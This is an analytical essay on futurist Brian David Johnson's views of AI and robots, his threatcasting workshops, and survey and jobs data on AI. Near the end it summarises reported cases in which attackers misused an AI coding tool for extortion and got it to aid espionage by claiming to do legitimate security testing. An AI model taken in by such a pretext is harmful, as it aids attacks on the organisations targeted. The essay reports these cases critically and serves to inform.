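# Brian David Johnson on AI and robots: the future as something people build

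## Who is Brian David Johnson, and what does he mean by "the future is built by people"?

Brian David Johnson is an American futurist, engineer and science-fiction writer. He was the chip maker Intel's first futurist, from 2009 to 2016. Johnson explained in Tech Arena's *Brian David Johnson Interview Transcript*, a podcast from January 2023, that Intel took about ten years to design, develop and deploy a chip, so its engineers needed to know what people would want to do with computers a decade later. His job was to work that out and write a specification for use in the chip's design.

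Since 2016 he has worked mainly from Arizona State University. His staff profile there, *Brian Johnson*, lists him as futurist in residence and says that he teaches at its School for the Future of Innovation in Society. He runs the university's Threatcasting Lab, where he applies his methods to threats. He also has a private practice. In *Rules Don't Apply*, Manning (2024) names governments, armed forces, companies and NATO among the groups he has worked with.

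He brings much the same message to all of them. "The future is built every day by the actions of people," he said in *Inventing the Future*, a 2017 podcast from The Pew Charitable Trusts. He uses the line to counter fear of robots and AI, and the feeling that somebody or something has already decided the future of these machines. Taken alone, the line is close to a truism, since chips, laws and robots all have makers, but the claims Johnson bases on it are more contestable.

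### Futurecasting and backcasting

Johnson calls his method futurecasting. He models good and bad futures about ten years out and works back to what to do now. As he described it in the 2017 podcast, he begins by collecting material from social science, technical research, cultural history, economics and trend data. He adds a little science fiction because a story lets people argue about the human, legal and ethical effects of something that does not exist yet. He picks ten years because it is "too far", beyond most product and election cycles and further than most economists will go. Then he asks which future the client wants and which the client wants to avoid.

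Reasoning back from an imagined future to the steps and warning signs that would come before it is called backcasting. Johnson starts ten years ahead and asks what has to be in place eight years from now, then four, and what somebody could start today. He limits this last question to "the things that are in my control or in my organization's control".

A talk he gave in November 2017 illustrates his method. According to ASU News' *Technology may be disruptive but don't fear it, ASU's futurist says*, he described a building that makes the people in it feel secure and welcome. It would be one of his "sentient tools", his term for machines that sense their surroundings, process what they sense, recognise their user and communicate, but lack human-like consciousness. He then asked whether anyone was educating the workforce to deal with such tools in 10 to 15 years' time, and answered, "We're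 not, but we need to."

Johnson's main example is television over the internet. He recalled in 2023 that a room of about 600 people laughed at him when he proposed it in the late 1990s. Intel brought him in to work on it in the early 2000s, and by the pandemic it was part of everyday life. The example shows that people can decide on a future and then make it, but he picked a success. In Junkee's *What Even Is A Futurist?*, an undated interview from his Intel years, the most striking project in his laboratory was a smartphone that could get up and walk over to check on an elderly owner, which phones still don't do. Intel also sold billions of chips, so its plans had more influence than most people's do.

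### Four claims in one slogan

Johnson's argument contains four claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others. The mildest is that the future is not fixed. In the January 2023 interview he joked that people ask him about the future as if everyone were travelling to Des Moines, Iowa, together, and they want to know what it will be like and how to prepare. He tells them that they don't have to go to Des Moines, and that Seattle is beautiful too. This claim requires only that more than one outcome is still possible and that what people do affects which one happens. Few people would deny that if pressed, though many talk as if the future were fixed.

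He also holds that people and companies act, and that "AI" does not. In November 2023, he told The Creative Process, an interview series, that when somebody asks him about the future of AI, he replies, "What do we want the future of AI to be?" He complained there that news reports treat AI as a thing that sprang fully formed out of the ground and now walks around affecting jobs, when companies and other organisations are responsible for those effects. This is a useful point to remember when reading the news, because a headline about AI replacing accountants leaves out the firm that chose to buy the software and dismiss them. His claim holds up well as a statement about responsibility but is weaker as a statement about causes, because an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction, can take steps that nobody chose individually, even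 though people built it and set it running.

Johnson says that predictions take away people's agency, their power to choose and act to change the future, which is an odd claim given his job title. "I don't make predictions about the future," he told Junkee. By January 2023 he had gone further, saying that anyone who gives you a prediction, or tells you that you are a failure, is taking away your agency and is "a toxic person".

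Johnson makes predictions himself, despite warning against them. In the Junkee interview he expected that by around 2020 chips would be small enough to turn anything into a computer. ASU News reports that he told the 2017 audience that autonomous transport by land, sea and air was coming. In the same interview where he warned listeners to beware of predictions, he said that over ten years AI would spread through all software and then go unnoticed, as electricity did. People still notice AI, but it has spread as he expected. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 60% of US adults read AI summaries above their search results and 18% own a doorbell with AI in it.

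Johnson could answer that he forecasts what technology will be able to do and leaves open what people will do with it. That division is sensible, and nobody could write a chip specification without it. But then he doesn't object to prediction itself. A flood forecast doesn't take away residents' agency, because it gives them time to move. His warning is fair when it applies to forecasts that present an outcome as certain without saying what might change it, because those do the damage.

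Johnson said in November 2023 that what scares him most about the future is people giving up their agency so that they "let other people design their futures for them". The word "let" suggests that people once controlled the design and gave that control to others.

Johnson's message has changed very little in fourteen years. In *Intel's Futurist Brian David Johnson*, Danaylov (2012) chose "Don't let the future happen to you" as his favourite line from their conversation, and Johnson told the Pew podcast nearly the same thing five years later. ANU School of Cybernetics' *Think Like A Futurist* (2024), the Australian university's write-up of a talk he gave there, ends with a future "built by people for people". The show notes to The Evolution Partners' *AI, Threats and Human Agency with Brian David Johnson*, a podcast episode online by June 2026, list as a takeaway that "Technology doesn't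 decide the future; humans must actively shape it." The wording of the last two quotations is his hosts', but it fits what he had said before.

Over the same years, AI went from laboratory projects to chatbots that half of American adults use. A message that stayed the same throughout may be a sound principle, or it may be general advice about how to live that no news about AI could change and that has little to do with AI in particular.

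### Fatalism and technological determinism

Johnson argues against fatalism, the belief that an outcome will come whatever anyone does. Fatalism is easy to confuse with technological determinism, the view that technology shapes how people live more than people shape technology, but a person can hold either without the other. A determinist may think AI is bound to remake work and still campaign to influence which AI systems companies build. Someone who rejects determinism may believe that a handful of companies decide everything and conclude that there is no point in acting. Johnson's insistence that companies act, and "AI" does not, answers the determinist but not this fatalist, who already agrees with it.

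David Vivancos, who runs MindBigData.com in Madrid, says that AI is unavoidable. He calls resistance to it an illusion of choice and likens it to resisting the evolution of language. Early adopters, he writes, "already recognize the inevitable". He expects "forced adaptation" for every holdout once economic collapse, the loss of talented people and weak security have made refusal unsustainable. His essay appears in *The Ultimate Team-Up*, by Smart, Vivancos and colleagues, a chapter of a report on human resilience by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University. The center gathered written answers from experts between December 2025 and February 2026 and does not claim that the sample is representative.

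That is fatalism only about whether AI will spread. Vivancos goes on to say that the real choice is what role humans will play, and that people who hesitate will lose their chance to shape it. His practical advice, to get involved early, could have come from Johnson. Johnson expects AI in all software, so he is closer to Vivancos on adoption than the Des Moines joke would suggest. They differ mostly on whether refusing some use of AI is a way of shaping the future or of being left behind.

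The science-fiction writer David Brin, another contributor to the Elon project, argues in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (2026) that the structures people build around AI will determine the future, and that the abundance AI can generate will spread only if people design systems to distribute it. Brin shares Johnson's view that people build the future, but he emphasizes institutions, which people have to build together.

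### From "people" to one person

Johnson made his strongest claim about what an individual can do in the 2017 podcast. "You control your future," he told listeners, and said they would build the future of their family, community, church, state, country and world. The claim stops being true somewhere along that list, because most people have a good deal of say over their own plans but almost none over their country's. People make the future together, but it doesn't follow that any one of them can change it, just as voters decide an election together even when no single ballot would have changed the result.

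*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025. Asked how much control they had over whether AI was used in their lives, 57% said not too much or none, 30% said some, and 13% said a great deal or quite a bit. The share who wanted more control was 61%, up from 55% a year earlier.

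These numbers fit people who have judged their position correctly just as well as they fit the surrender Johnson might see in them. "Let" doesn't accurately describe what has happened to most of these people. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, 31% of those with jobs said their job requires them to use AI. (The sample was not random, but the researchers weighted the answers to match the population.) Those workers can refuse only by risking their jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 5% of adults think the people or organisations leading AI development represent their interests. The share who disagree rose from 37% to 47% in a year, and nearly all the rest said they did not know enough to judge.

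Johnson's reply, given in November 2023, is that young people can shape their own future and have "the power when working with others to have an even broader impact". He is surely right. John Smart, a futurist whose essay appears alongside that of Vivancos, cites research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Mark Lichbach for the claim that no government has withstood a nonviolent movement that mobilised 3.5% of the population, which in the United States would be roughly 12 million people. But the figure concerns movements against governments, and it is not obvious that it applies to companies that compete across borders. Working with others on that scale would take an enormous amount of organising, and in his reply Johnson does not explain how anyone would do it.

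Many people appear to agree that AI needs more control, but doubt that the government can provide it. In the Rutgers University survey, 59% of adults wanted strict regulation of AI, including 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans. Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% think AI is advancing too quickly, and that 67% have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. Young people, whom Johnson makes a point of visiting in schools, have a further worry. A pollster writing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that in focus groups they feared AI was moving power away from workers like them and towards companies and employers.

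When discussing threats in the January 2023 interview, Johnson said that it is wrong to talk about technology alone, and that one has to ask who can use a technology and on whom, taking old inequities and power structures into account. He says much less about power when he is encouraging individuals. His method, backcasting, is also more modest than his slogan, since it involves only steps that a person or their organisation can control. For Intel, those steps included designing a chip. A nurse or a student who used the method honestly would often find that the first step was to join a larger group.

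There is still a good reason to tell that nurse to reject fatalism. If a thousand people each decide that effort is pointless, nobody acts, and their pessimism becomes self-fulfilling. Advice against giving up can therefore be right for all of them, even if each has only a tiny influence. It gives them a reason to try, but it doesn't establish how likely they are to succeed, and Johnson can't answer that question under his rule against predictions.

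## Why does he tell people not to fear robots and AI?

Johnson thinks that fear is one of the main reasons people give up their say in the future. During his Intel years, he told Bethune in an interview for the Canadian magazine Maclean's that "being afraid of the future means we're giving up our power". He said people evolved to jump when a twig snapped behind them because the noise could be a sabre-toothed tiger, but now that the tigers are gone, the same reaction "blocks us from coming up with the really great ideas". In ASU News' *The future doesn't have to be scary*, from January 2016, he said, "Nobody ever had a genius idea out of fear." A colleague had once told him that fear makes you stupid, and Johnson said that a frightened brain can fight, flee or freeze.

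He accepts that some fears are justified. In Scientific American's *Intel Futurist Discusses Data's Secret Life, the Ghost of Computing*, he said that about half the questions at his lectures came from people worried about something, and complained that fear sells and even affects policy. He wanted people to look at the facts, set aside what shouldn't frighten them and "really dig into" what should. This is the most sensible version of his case, but it is hard to apply to a technology that is ten years away, because many of the facts don't exist yet and a lack of evidence so far doesn't make a fear unfounded.

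Johnson's best-known joke about robots doesn't address people's main worry, which is mostly about future robots. He told Bethune that people go very quickly from big data to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, but that the real "robopocalypse" looks like a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner. When Bethune raised this objection, Johnson agreed that the Roomba was an autonomous robot, then changed the example. He used the Roomba again in a New York keynote, reported in eWeek's *Intel Chips, 3D Printing Could Put a Robot in Every Home*, to point out that homes now held more robots than factories did.

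### Does fear stop people having good ideas?

Psychologists have studied this for about forty years, and their findings partly support him. Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad (2008), in *A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research*, found that fear and anxiety were linked to lower creativity, especially less flexible thinking. Sadness made no difference. The results were mostly the same for students and other adults, and for experiments and correlational studies. Byron and Khazanchi (2011), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the relationship of state and trait anxiety*, pooled 59 samples and also found that anxious people did worse on creative tasks.

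But the effect looks small. Huang and Yu (2025), in *The double-edged sword of stress*, combined the results of experiments that deliberately put people under stress, and found that it lowered creative performance by a fifth of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average stressed person still beats about 42% of the unstressed ones. Time pressure and physical stress lowered performance more, by 0.45 of a standard deviation. The threat of being judged by other people had no clear effect when it was mild but did harm when it was severe. These kinds of stress are not quite the same as worrying about robots, but the results suggest that the amount of fear matters a great deal.

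What replaces the fear also matters. De Dreu, Baas and Nijstad, in *Hedonic Tone and Activation Level in the Mood–Creativity Link*, argue that people can reach new ideas by thinking flexibly or by persisting, and that moods that stir them up help more than moods that slow them down. On their account, angry and fearful people produce more ideas, and more original ones, than relaxed or serene people. Johnson told ASU News that people often stand up at his talks and get angry with him, and that he tries to calm them down. If De Dreu and colleagues are right, he would do better to get them excited. Even that would not achieve much, since Ivcevic (2023), in *What is the role of emotions in creativity?*, reports that the boost from a happy mood is small and doesn't last.

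A study by the psychologist Hansika Kapoor and colleagues comes closer to what Johnson does with his audiences. Dolan (2025) reports in *Anxiety boosts idea quantity but hinders creative originality, study suggests* that the researchers asked 647 people to imagine a first date. Half had to list everything that could go right, and half everything that could go wrong. The second group came up with more ideas, but less original ones. More optimistic people listed fewer ways for the date to go wrong. Kapoor regards this as healthy, and it probably is for someone going on a date, but it could be a handicap for someone checking a robot's design, whose job is to think of things that could go wrong.

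So "fear makes you stupid" exaggerates a real but modest effect. The studies also measure performance on short tasks, so they provide little evidence about what fear gets people to do over months, such as turning up to a public meeting. Johnson does not dismiss worry entirely. The Creative Process quotes him saying "Being worried about the future is just that–worry", but he told ASU News it was good that parents worried about technology stealing their daughters, because it showed they loved them. He wants people to go on to say what they will do about their worries.

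### A robot that wants to play

Johnson has also tried to make robots less frightening by building one. At a New York conference in 2014, he launched Jimmy, the first robot from his 21st Century Robot project. According to 3D Printing Industry's *Intel's Open Source 3D Printable Robot*, he had spent eight years writing science fiction about the robot he wanted, and decided that above all it had to be cute and non-threatening. Owners would 3D-print the parts and install apps as they do on a phone. In VentureBeat's *Intel researcher debuts 3D printed open source robot Jimmy*, he said it would go on sale within months for less than $1,000 and he hoped to halve the price.

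Johnson says in *21st Century Robot* that he more or less made up the project's manifesto on the phone in his kitchen. Its principles were that anyone should be able to design and build a robot, that every robot should have a name, and that the designs should be open source so that people control the technology they use. Before starting, builders were also supposed to write a story about living with their robot, including what could go wrong.

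Johnson got some of his ideas from children. In *Brian David Johnson on Futurecasting, Threatcasting, and Building Our Children's Robots*, Johnson (2017) said that adults "have always treated robots as slaves" and give them dirty, dangerous or dull work. When he asked schoolchildren what their robots would do, they wanted one to play Legos with them, sing or dance. He concluded that children have fewer preconceptions about robots and can imagine a different relationship with machines.

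That may be true, but his questions influenced the children's answers. He asked what their robot's name was and what it would do while they were at school, and a child who has just named a robot is already thinking of it as a friend. A cute face also changes how people feel about a robot without changing its software. The open-source designs are a better answer to fear, because an owner who can read and alter the software has some control over the machine. Most people who use AI today lack that control because they use a service that a company runs and can change whenever it likes.

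### Tools "under the control of humans"

Johnson's picture of AI is less playful. In an undated essay for the consulting firm Frost & Sullivan, he expanded on the four abilities that define his sentient tools. Such a tool senses through networks as well as its own sensors, learns as it goes, treats each user as an individual and communicates by voice, image, sound or touch. It may think and move with some autonomy, but it does a specific task "under the control of humans".

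The reassurance in those last words comes from Johnson's definition of a tool as something that an operator uses. By that definition, a machine that slipped out of human control would no longer be a sentient tool, but it could still hurt people. His manifesto also says that a 21st Century Robot "isn't a puppet" and should think for itself and make decisions. A robot can do that and still be a tool if it decides things only within limits that people set. But then engineers have to build those limits and check that they hold, and some researchers fear that AI will act on aims nobody chose.

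He also expects AI to become boring. In a 2023 interview with Tech Arena, he compared it to electricity, saying that nobody picks up a lamp and marvels that it isn't an oil lamp. AI already lands planes and helps people choose music, he said, and few of them think about it. This is a plausible forecast of how people will feel, but it is hard to reconcile with his advice on taking control. When one of the angry men at his talks said that his family kept the television off at dinner, Johnson replied, "Good, you get to decide. The TV does not." A television has an off switch, and everyone at the table can see whether it is on. If AI becomes an unnoticed part of all software, as he expects, people will find it much harder to decide when to do without it.

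### "You are about to lose your job to a robot"

That sentence opens an essay by Johnson (2018), in *Our Sentient Future*, for CMSWire, a website about the digital workplace. He then tells readers that they will be fine if they think like a futurist. His example is Studebaker, a carriage maker that moved into cars. Its president, Fred Fish, thought cars would only supplement draft animals because farmers would never be able to afford a car. Henry Ford used management science to cut costs until farmers could. Johnson advises readers to follow Ford's example rather than Fish's by reading published university research, picking out technologies that solve a problem people care about and can cover their costs, and using the data to win over upper management.

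Johnson campaigns against fatalism, yet he treats a surprising amount of the future as settled. He calls cars "inevitable" and says that jobs will go away. Sentient tools will disrupt the way people live, "that's for certain", and he says no amount of fighting, fleeing or freezing will prevent it. Readers can choose only the shape of the change. Later, in 2023, he would give people more choice, telling them that they didn't have to go to Des Moines at all. His advice also suits people who have a budget and a boss to persuade, and his Studebaker story leaves out the workers who built the carriages.

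His reassurance was harsher by 2023, when he told Tech Arena that if a robot or AI can take your job, "your job probably sucked because you were a robot". He argued that factories had treated people as machines since the Industrial Revolution, and that real machines could now take over and free people for work that needs creativity, humour and conversation. Manning reports that he told an Australian podcast much the same in 2024. For people who lose their jobs, he pointed to the example of travel agents, saying that the internet displaced most of them and they "moved on" to other things instead of sitting around disgruntled.

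Johnson gave no figures for what happened to the travel agents. Luke Tate, who ran ASU's Opportunity Initiatives, spoke at the same 2017 conference where Johnson told Arizonans not to be afraid. According to ASU News, Tate said that the United States had lost 100,000 retail jobs in about six months. He expected automation to destroy a larger share of jobs in parts of the West Valley, near Phoenix, than in Chandler, which already had technology employers and where more jobs would evolve.

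*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes newer and better evidence from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study work and skills. The researchers found that the US economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had stayed on its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly never hired these workers, rather than laying them off.

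The researchers name AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of the gap, and the old trend might not have continued. The subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", is more definite. The best evidence for it is that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while that share hardly changed across the whole economy. This points towards AI, although the same industries may also have overhired during the pandemic.

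Studies of new graduates have had similar findings. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to find work at first, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they went into lower-paying sectors. Johnson's career advice in the Maclean's interview was "Learn to code," but Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, writes that for some graduates, especially those who studied computer science, entering the job market was as hard as graduating into a major recession.

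There is also evidence against large job losses. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude a lot with those where they use it little, before and after 2023. They found no detectable effect on employment. But real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the heavily exposed occupations, and by 10.7% among the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners saw no significant change. These results don't necessarily contradict the others, because Edlich and Slok looked at whole occupations up to 2025, and a firm that hires fewer beginners will take years to shrink noticeably.

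Johnson was right that people are not obsolete. In 2017 The Pew Charitable Trusts had him on its podcast to discuss an Oxford estimate that robots could take over 47% of jobs within two decades, and nine years later the US economy is still adding jobs overall. His claim about what kind of job disappears has held up less well. People need the income even from bad jobs, and dull work can also be training. A junior analyst's spreadsheets may be dull enough to give to a machine, but working on them is how the analyst learns to do a senior job, and the Burning Glass researchers worry that young workers will lose that experience.

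"They'll move on" needs qualifying too. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. The report expects the economy to create more jobs than automation replaces. But only about one in seven of those workers could switch to a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential.

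In an essay quoted by Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three presidents, argues that the government should aim for full employment because a tight job market "gives workers options" in a way that cash payments do not. Full employment would do more for most people's agency than thinking like a futurist. By Johnson's rule of sorting founded fears from unfounded ones, fears about first office jobs are now worth digging into. Johnson's 2017 warning that nobody was preparing workers for sentient tools was more useful than telling them not to be afraid.

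### Is AI like a hammer?

Johnson's reassurance rests on the idea that technology is just a tool, like a hammer. He told Bethune that nobody can make a hammer that will drive a nail but can't bash somebody's skull in, so the danger comes from people, and people can create safeguards. In 2023 he said that we aren't all walking around with hammers in our heads because we have laws, culture and norms. The comparison is therefore compatible with regulation, although in 2016 he suggested that there would be less need for government oversight if people used technology to solve big enough problems.

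Johnson made the hammer comparison in the Maclean's interview after Bethune pressed him about data. He had been praising an app that the US military used to help soldiers with post-traumatic stress. It tracked whom they called, what music they played and whether they were moving around, so that doctors could step in or alert the family. Bethune remarked that this had more potential for abuse than a vacuum cleaner. The hammer comparison is a poor answer to him, because a hammer does not collect data on the person holding it, while the app let other people monitor the soldier carrying the phone. Somebody also had to decide in advance which behaviour the app would treat as a bad sign and who would be told about it.

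Many people who study technology think that tools are never neutral. David Guston, a professor in the same ASU school as Johnson, gave a talk on AI and work in April 2026, summarised in ASU News' *Guston's remarks on AI lead new salon format for Arizona Talks*. He agrees with Johnson that technologies result from human choices. He adds that technologies work largely because they are parts of systems, that we then have to care for them and respond to them, and that they structure society much as laws do. Ben Zevenbergen, a specialist in responsible design, goes further in Berkeley Lab's *From Lab to Lifeworld* and says that people who design things are also "designing humanity at the same time".

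Johnson himself supplies some good evidence that tools reshape their users. He told Tech Arena how the car changed roads, petrol stations, laws and the way Americans live, and none of that required anyone to misuse a car. In 2016 he said that he spent more time with his phone than with his family, and that it was ridiculous that the phone still didn't know him. Someone who thinks tools reshape their users would say the phone had already changed how he lived. He also believes that people fill their machines with their hopes and dreams, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine is only a hammer.

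He gives a partial answer when he asks, about threats, who can use a technology and on whom. These questions work well for the soldier's phone, because answering them means considering the doctors and commanders at the other end. They also apply to an employer who uses AI to avoid hiring beginners. They help less when nobody means harm and the damage comes from thousands of ordinary decisions, each reasonable for the firm that makes it.

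Johnson does admit to one fear about machines. When ASU News asked him in 2016 what he was afraid of, he said that he had researched evil for a book and decided that it "is not understanding the consequences of what's going on", rather than a demonic force. He hopes that people will design machines to be their "better angels", without human flaws, but he worries that if they don't put their humanity into the machines, they will be "creating machines of evil". A calm engineer with good intentions could do this by failing to think far enough ahead.

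## How does he use imagined disasters, and does it work?

Johnson's remedy for failing to think ahead is to imagine the harm in detail and then work out how to prevent it. He told ASU News in 2016 that "we have to be responsible for our dystopias", and said he asks people to describe their fears and then say what they will do about them. In 2023 he told Tech Arena that anyone who announces that we are all going to die is "the worst party guest ever", and he made the same point about responsibility.

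The rule lets him call himself an optimist while he studies weapons of mass destruction for NATO. In the 2023 interview he said that optimism and pessimism are "not naturally occurring in the wild" and that he is "an optimist by choice". He means that he looks for something to do about a bad future, not that he expects a good one. Nobody can prove this kind of optimism wrong, but it is no guide to how likely the disaster is. Johnson blurs the line between choosing optimism and expecting a good future when he gives his reasons, because two of them are evidence about how things tend to turn out: he has seen his work on internet television succeed, and he keeps meeting capable people who want to make the world safer.

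Johnson's slogan about being responsible for your dystopia is good advice for someone kept awake by worry, but it shouldn't decide who may speak, because people often notice a danger before anyone knows how to fix it. Someone who smells gas should tell the neighbours even if she can't mend a pipe. Johnson is less strict in his own workshops, where experts bring their worries and other people work out what to do.

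### How threatcasting works

Threatcasting is futurecasting applied to threats, used to work out how people could disrupt, mitigate or recover from each one. Johnson and Vanatta (2019) date it to 2007 in *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?*. Natalie Vanatta worked at the Army Cyber Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy. Johnson and Vanatta contrast threatcasting with traditional scenario planning, in which a car company might take two forces, such as petrol prices and unemployment, and plan for each combination of high and low. They complain that this leaves out the details and treats the company as having little control.

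Vanatta and Johnson (2018) set out the steps in *Threatcasting*. Organisers ask leaders and outside thinkers what worries them most, and choose a few themes. Experts record 10- to 15-minute talks. Participants then split into groups of three or four, list the main points of the talks, mark each one as good or bad and note what somebody should do about it. Each group rolls a 20-sided die to pick one point from every talk, and has to imagine a future that includes them all. Rolling the die stops people from choosing the points that fit the future they already expect.

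The group then writes a science-fiction prototype, a short story about a person in a place with a problem. They decide on the character's family, job and home before introducing the threat. Then they work out what the attacker would need to cause the same event and what might get in the way. Moderators go round challenging anything implausible.

The group then starts backcasting. It lists "gates", things that defenders control, and "flags", events they can't control but should watch for as signs that the threat is getting closer. It also sets milestones for the next four years and the four after that. After the workshop, the lab's analysts compare the stories. Johnson said in his 2017 interview that the power of the method lies in the whole set, because patterns appear across many futures and the gaps show what nobody is talking about. But every group hears the same talks, so ten groups writing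 about the same danger don't provide ten independent reasons to worry about it.

### "The New Dogs of War"

In May 2017, 47 people from the armed forces, the Secret Service, universities, companies and other organisations spent two days at Arizona State University imagining how enemies might use AI. They produced 22 futures set in 2027. In *The New Dogs of War*, Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues (2017) drew three main threats from these futures.

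One was surveillance and coercion, in which an attacker uses AI to search posts, medical records and camera footage for somebody who has both a secret and useful access, and then blackmails that person.

Another was the "AI weapons factory". A nuclear weapons programme needs plutonium and centrifuges, which inspectors can search for, but a team building AI weapons could look just like a video-game studio. In one story, a technology tycoon moves his researchers to a small, rich country to build an AI that will manage the world's energy, and they don't know they are building weapons for their hosts.

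The last was "careless destabilisation", in which AI undermines jobs and public trust and nobody corrects the problem, although everyone is tracking it. One story follows a Houston rubbish-truck driver who now rides along in a driverless truck. He expects to lose that job too and starts thinking about how to make the system fail.

The report proposes actions for universities, companies, charities, individuals and governments. It suggests that companies consider off switches that disable an AI temporarily without destroying it, prevent anyone from having too much authority over data, and set up whistleblower programmes to protect people from blackmail. Its advice to individuals includes "Trust your gut." It recommends that governments keep humans in the loop, for example by having people carry out spot inspections at ports that rely on AI for security, and explore creating an international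 body to stop anyone turning AI into a weapon.

Much of this is vague. The report recommends that governments "explore" or "explore and debate" a disclosure law, a hardware register and the international body, and a government could do all of that and change nothing. The groups' original worksheets, printed at the back, are more useful because they often name who is responsible and give a four-year window for each step. The main list of actions leaves out those dates.

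The workshop's rules also limited the disasters that people could imagine. On the second day, each group rolled a die to decide whether a criminal organisation (even) or a state (odd) was behind its threat, so no group could be assigned an accident. Some of the first day's stories don't depend on a villain, including one about a Nigerian mother who discovers a flaw in the AI doctors that everyone trusts. But the method works best for harm that somebody intends.

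### One story: the blackmailed programmer

"The Edge of Nothing" is about Harriet Downs, who programs AI trading software for Goldman Sachs in London. A man stops her on the train and shows her a video of a terrible mistake she made. He wants her to insert code that will make the software sell millions of shares at once, so that his friends can make billions by betting that the price will fall. The published story ends before she decides whether to do it.

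The group's worksheet adds that a Russian gang has used AI to work out where Harriet works, followed her through her phone's location and public cameras, and stolen the video from her augmented-reality glasses. She gives in and inserts the code. The bank's risk team arrives just afterwards, because its AI has used city cameras and face recognition to spot her with a colleague outside working hours, but the team shuts off her access too late. In the group's preferred version, the bank's AI has already put her chance of being blackmailed at 83%, and the bank freezes her access and offers her help before the gang can use her.

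Several of the report's proposals apply to this story. A whistleblower programme would give Harriet someone to tell, and Johnson and Vanatta suggest that a personnel manager who read about her might set up a safe way for staff to report crimes. Limiting any one person's authority would make her a less useful target for blackmail. An off switch could stop the trading software partway through the sale, but only if somebody noticed within about a second.

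The group's preferred defence is the most troubling one, because the bank would be doing to Harriet much of what the gang did. The participants recognised this, writing that the risk software would work much better if it also read private emails, card records and phone locations, and asking how much of this employees would accept. Their milestones call for stronger encryption and privacy laws, but also for better ways to predict which employees are vulnerable. A simpler rule, that a second programmer must approve every change to the trading code, would make the blackmail much harder without anyone watching Harriet. The story is still useful because it gets a bank to think about the problem, but a gripping plot can make a high-tech answer look better than a simple one.

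### How 2027 looks from late 2026

Johnson and colleagues called the futures possible threats. The stories were not predictions, so it would be unfair to mark each one right or wrong. But 2027 is only weeks away, so we can reasonably ask whether the participants were worrying about the right things.

In *Detecting and Countering Misuse of AI* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, described a case that closely matches the coercion in Harriet's story. A criminal had used Anthropic's coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The tool helped choose what to take and wrote extortion demands designed to put psychological pressure on each victim. The attacker threatened to publish the data, much as the man on the train threatens Harriet, but demanded money rather than sabotage.

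The idea of a weapons factory has proved less accurate. In *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. The hackers told this commercial product that they were doing legitimate security testing, and they didn't need a secret laboratory. The workshop's report also includes the question of how to stop people from corrupting an AI built for lawful purposes, which turned out to be more useful than the question of how to find the factory.

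Careless destabilisation is too broad to check properly. The report described a future in which enemies use AI to persuade citizens that their government would not help them, and roughly similar influence campaigns do exist. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five covert campaigns that used its models, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, but that none seemed to have gained much of an audience by using the models. The report also warned that people trust digital technology immediately and completely, but Americans are now wary of AI.

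Some of the proposed actions have happened. Harriet's group wanted phones to disguise their hardware addresses by default between 2018 and 2022, to make people harder to track, and Android and Apple phones began doing this on Wi-Fi networks in 2019 and 2020. The group also wanted a security label for connected devices, like the Energy Star label for efficient appliances, and the US government announced one in 2023. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar, although this requirement doesn't apply yet. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025 but restricted it to non-military matters, so it can't do the job proposed at the workshop.

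None of this shows that the workshop caused anything. Apple had started disguising addresses in a more limited way in 2014, three years before the workshop. The participants were practitioners who knew what their fields were already discussing, which probably explains why some of their ideas came true.

### Does the method prevent anything?

In a pandemic-era interview for Literary Hub, *Should We Be Optimists or Pessimists About the Future?*, Andrew Keen asked Johnson whether there was "any evidence that futurists make the future better". Johnson replied that he works with organisations to move towards better futures, and that over 25 years he had often seen that "yes, we actually can do it".

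That is weak evidence, because a consultant sees the clients who hired him and rarely finds out what they would have done without him. Still, the question is difficult for anyone in Johnson's position, because nobody can count the attacks that were prevented.

The most concrete success that Johnson and his collaborators report comes from a two-day event on supply chains held by Cisco, which makes networking equipment. The event was built around a story that Johnson wrote from an earlier threatcasting report. In the story, terrorists hack smart refrigerators into ordering far too much milk and vegetables, which clogs the ports and lets them sneak a radioactive bomb into New York. Johnson and Vanatta wrote that the companies at the event funded four of the five ideas it produced, but in *Threatcasting in a Military Setting* (Vanatta and Johnson, 2020) they wrote that all five got money. In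 it, they also quote the head of Cisco's lab as saying that its last three events had led to six investments, two of which still existed.

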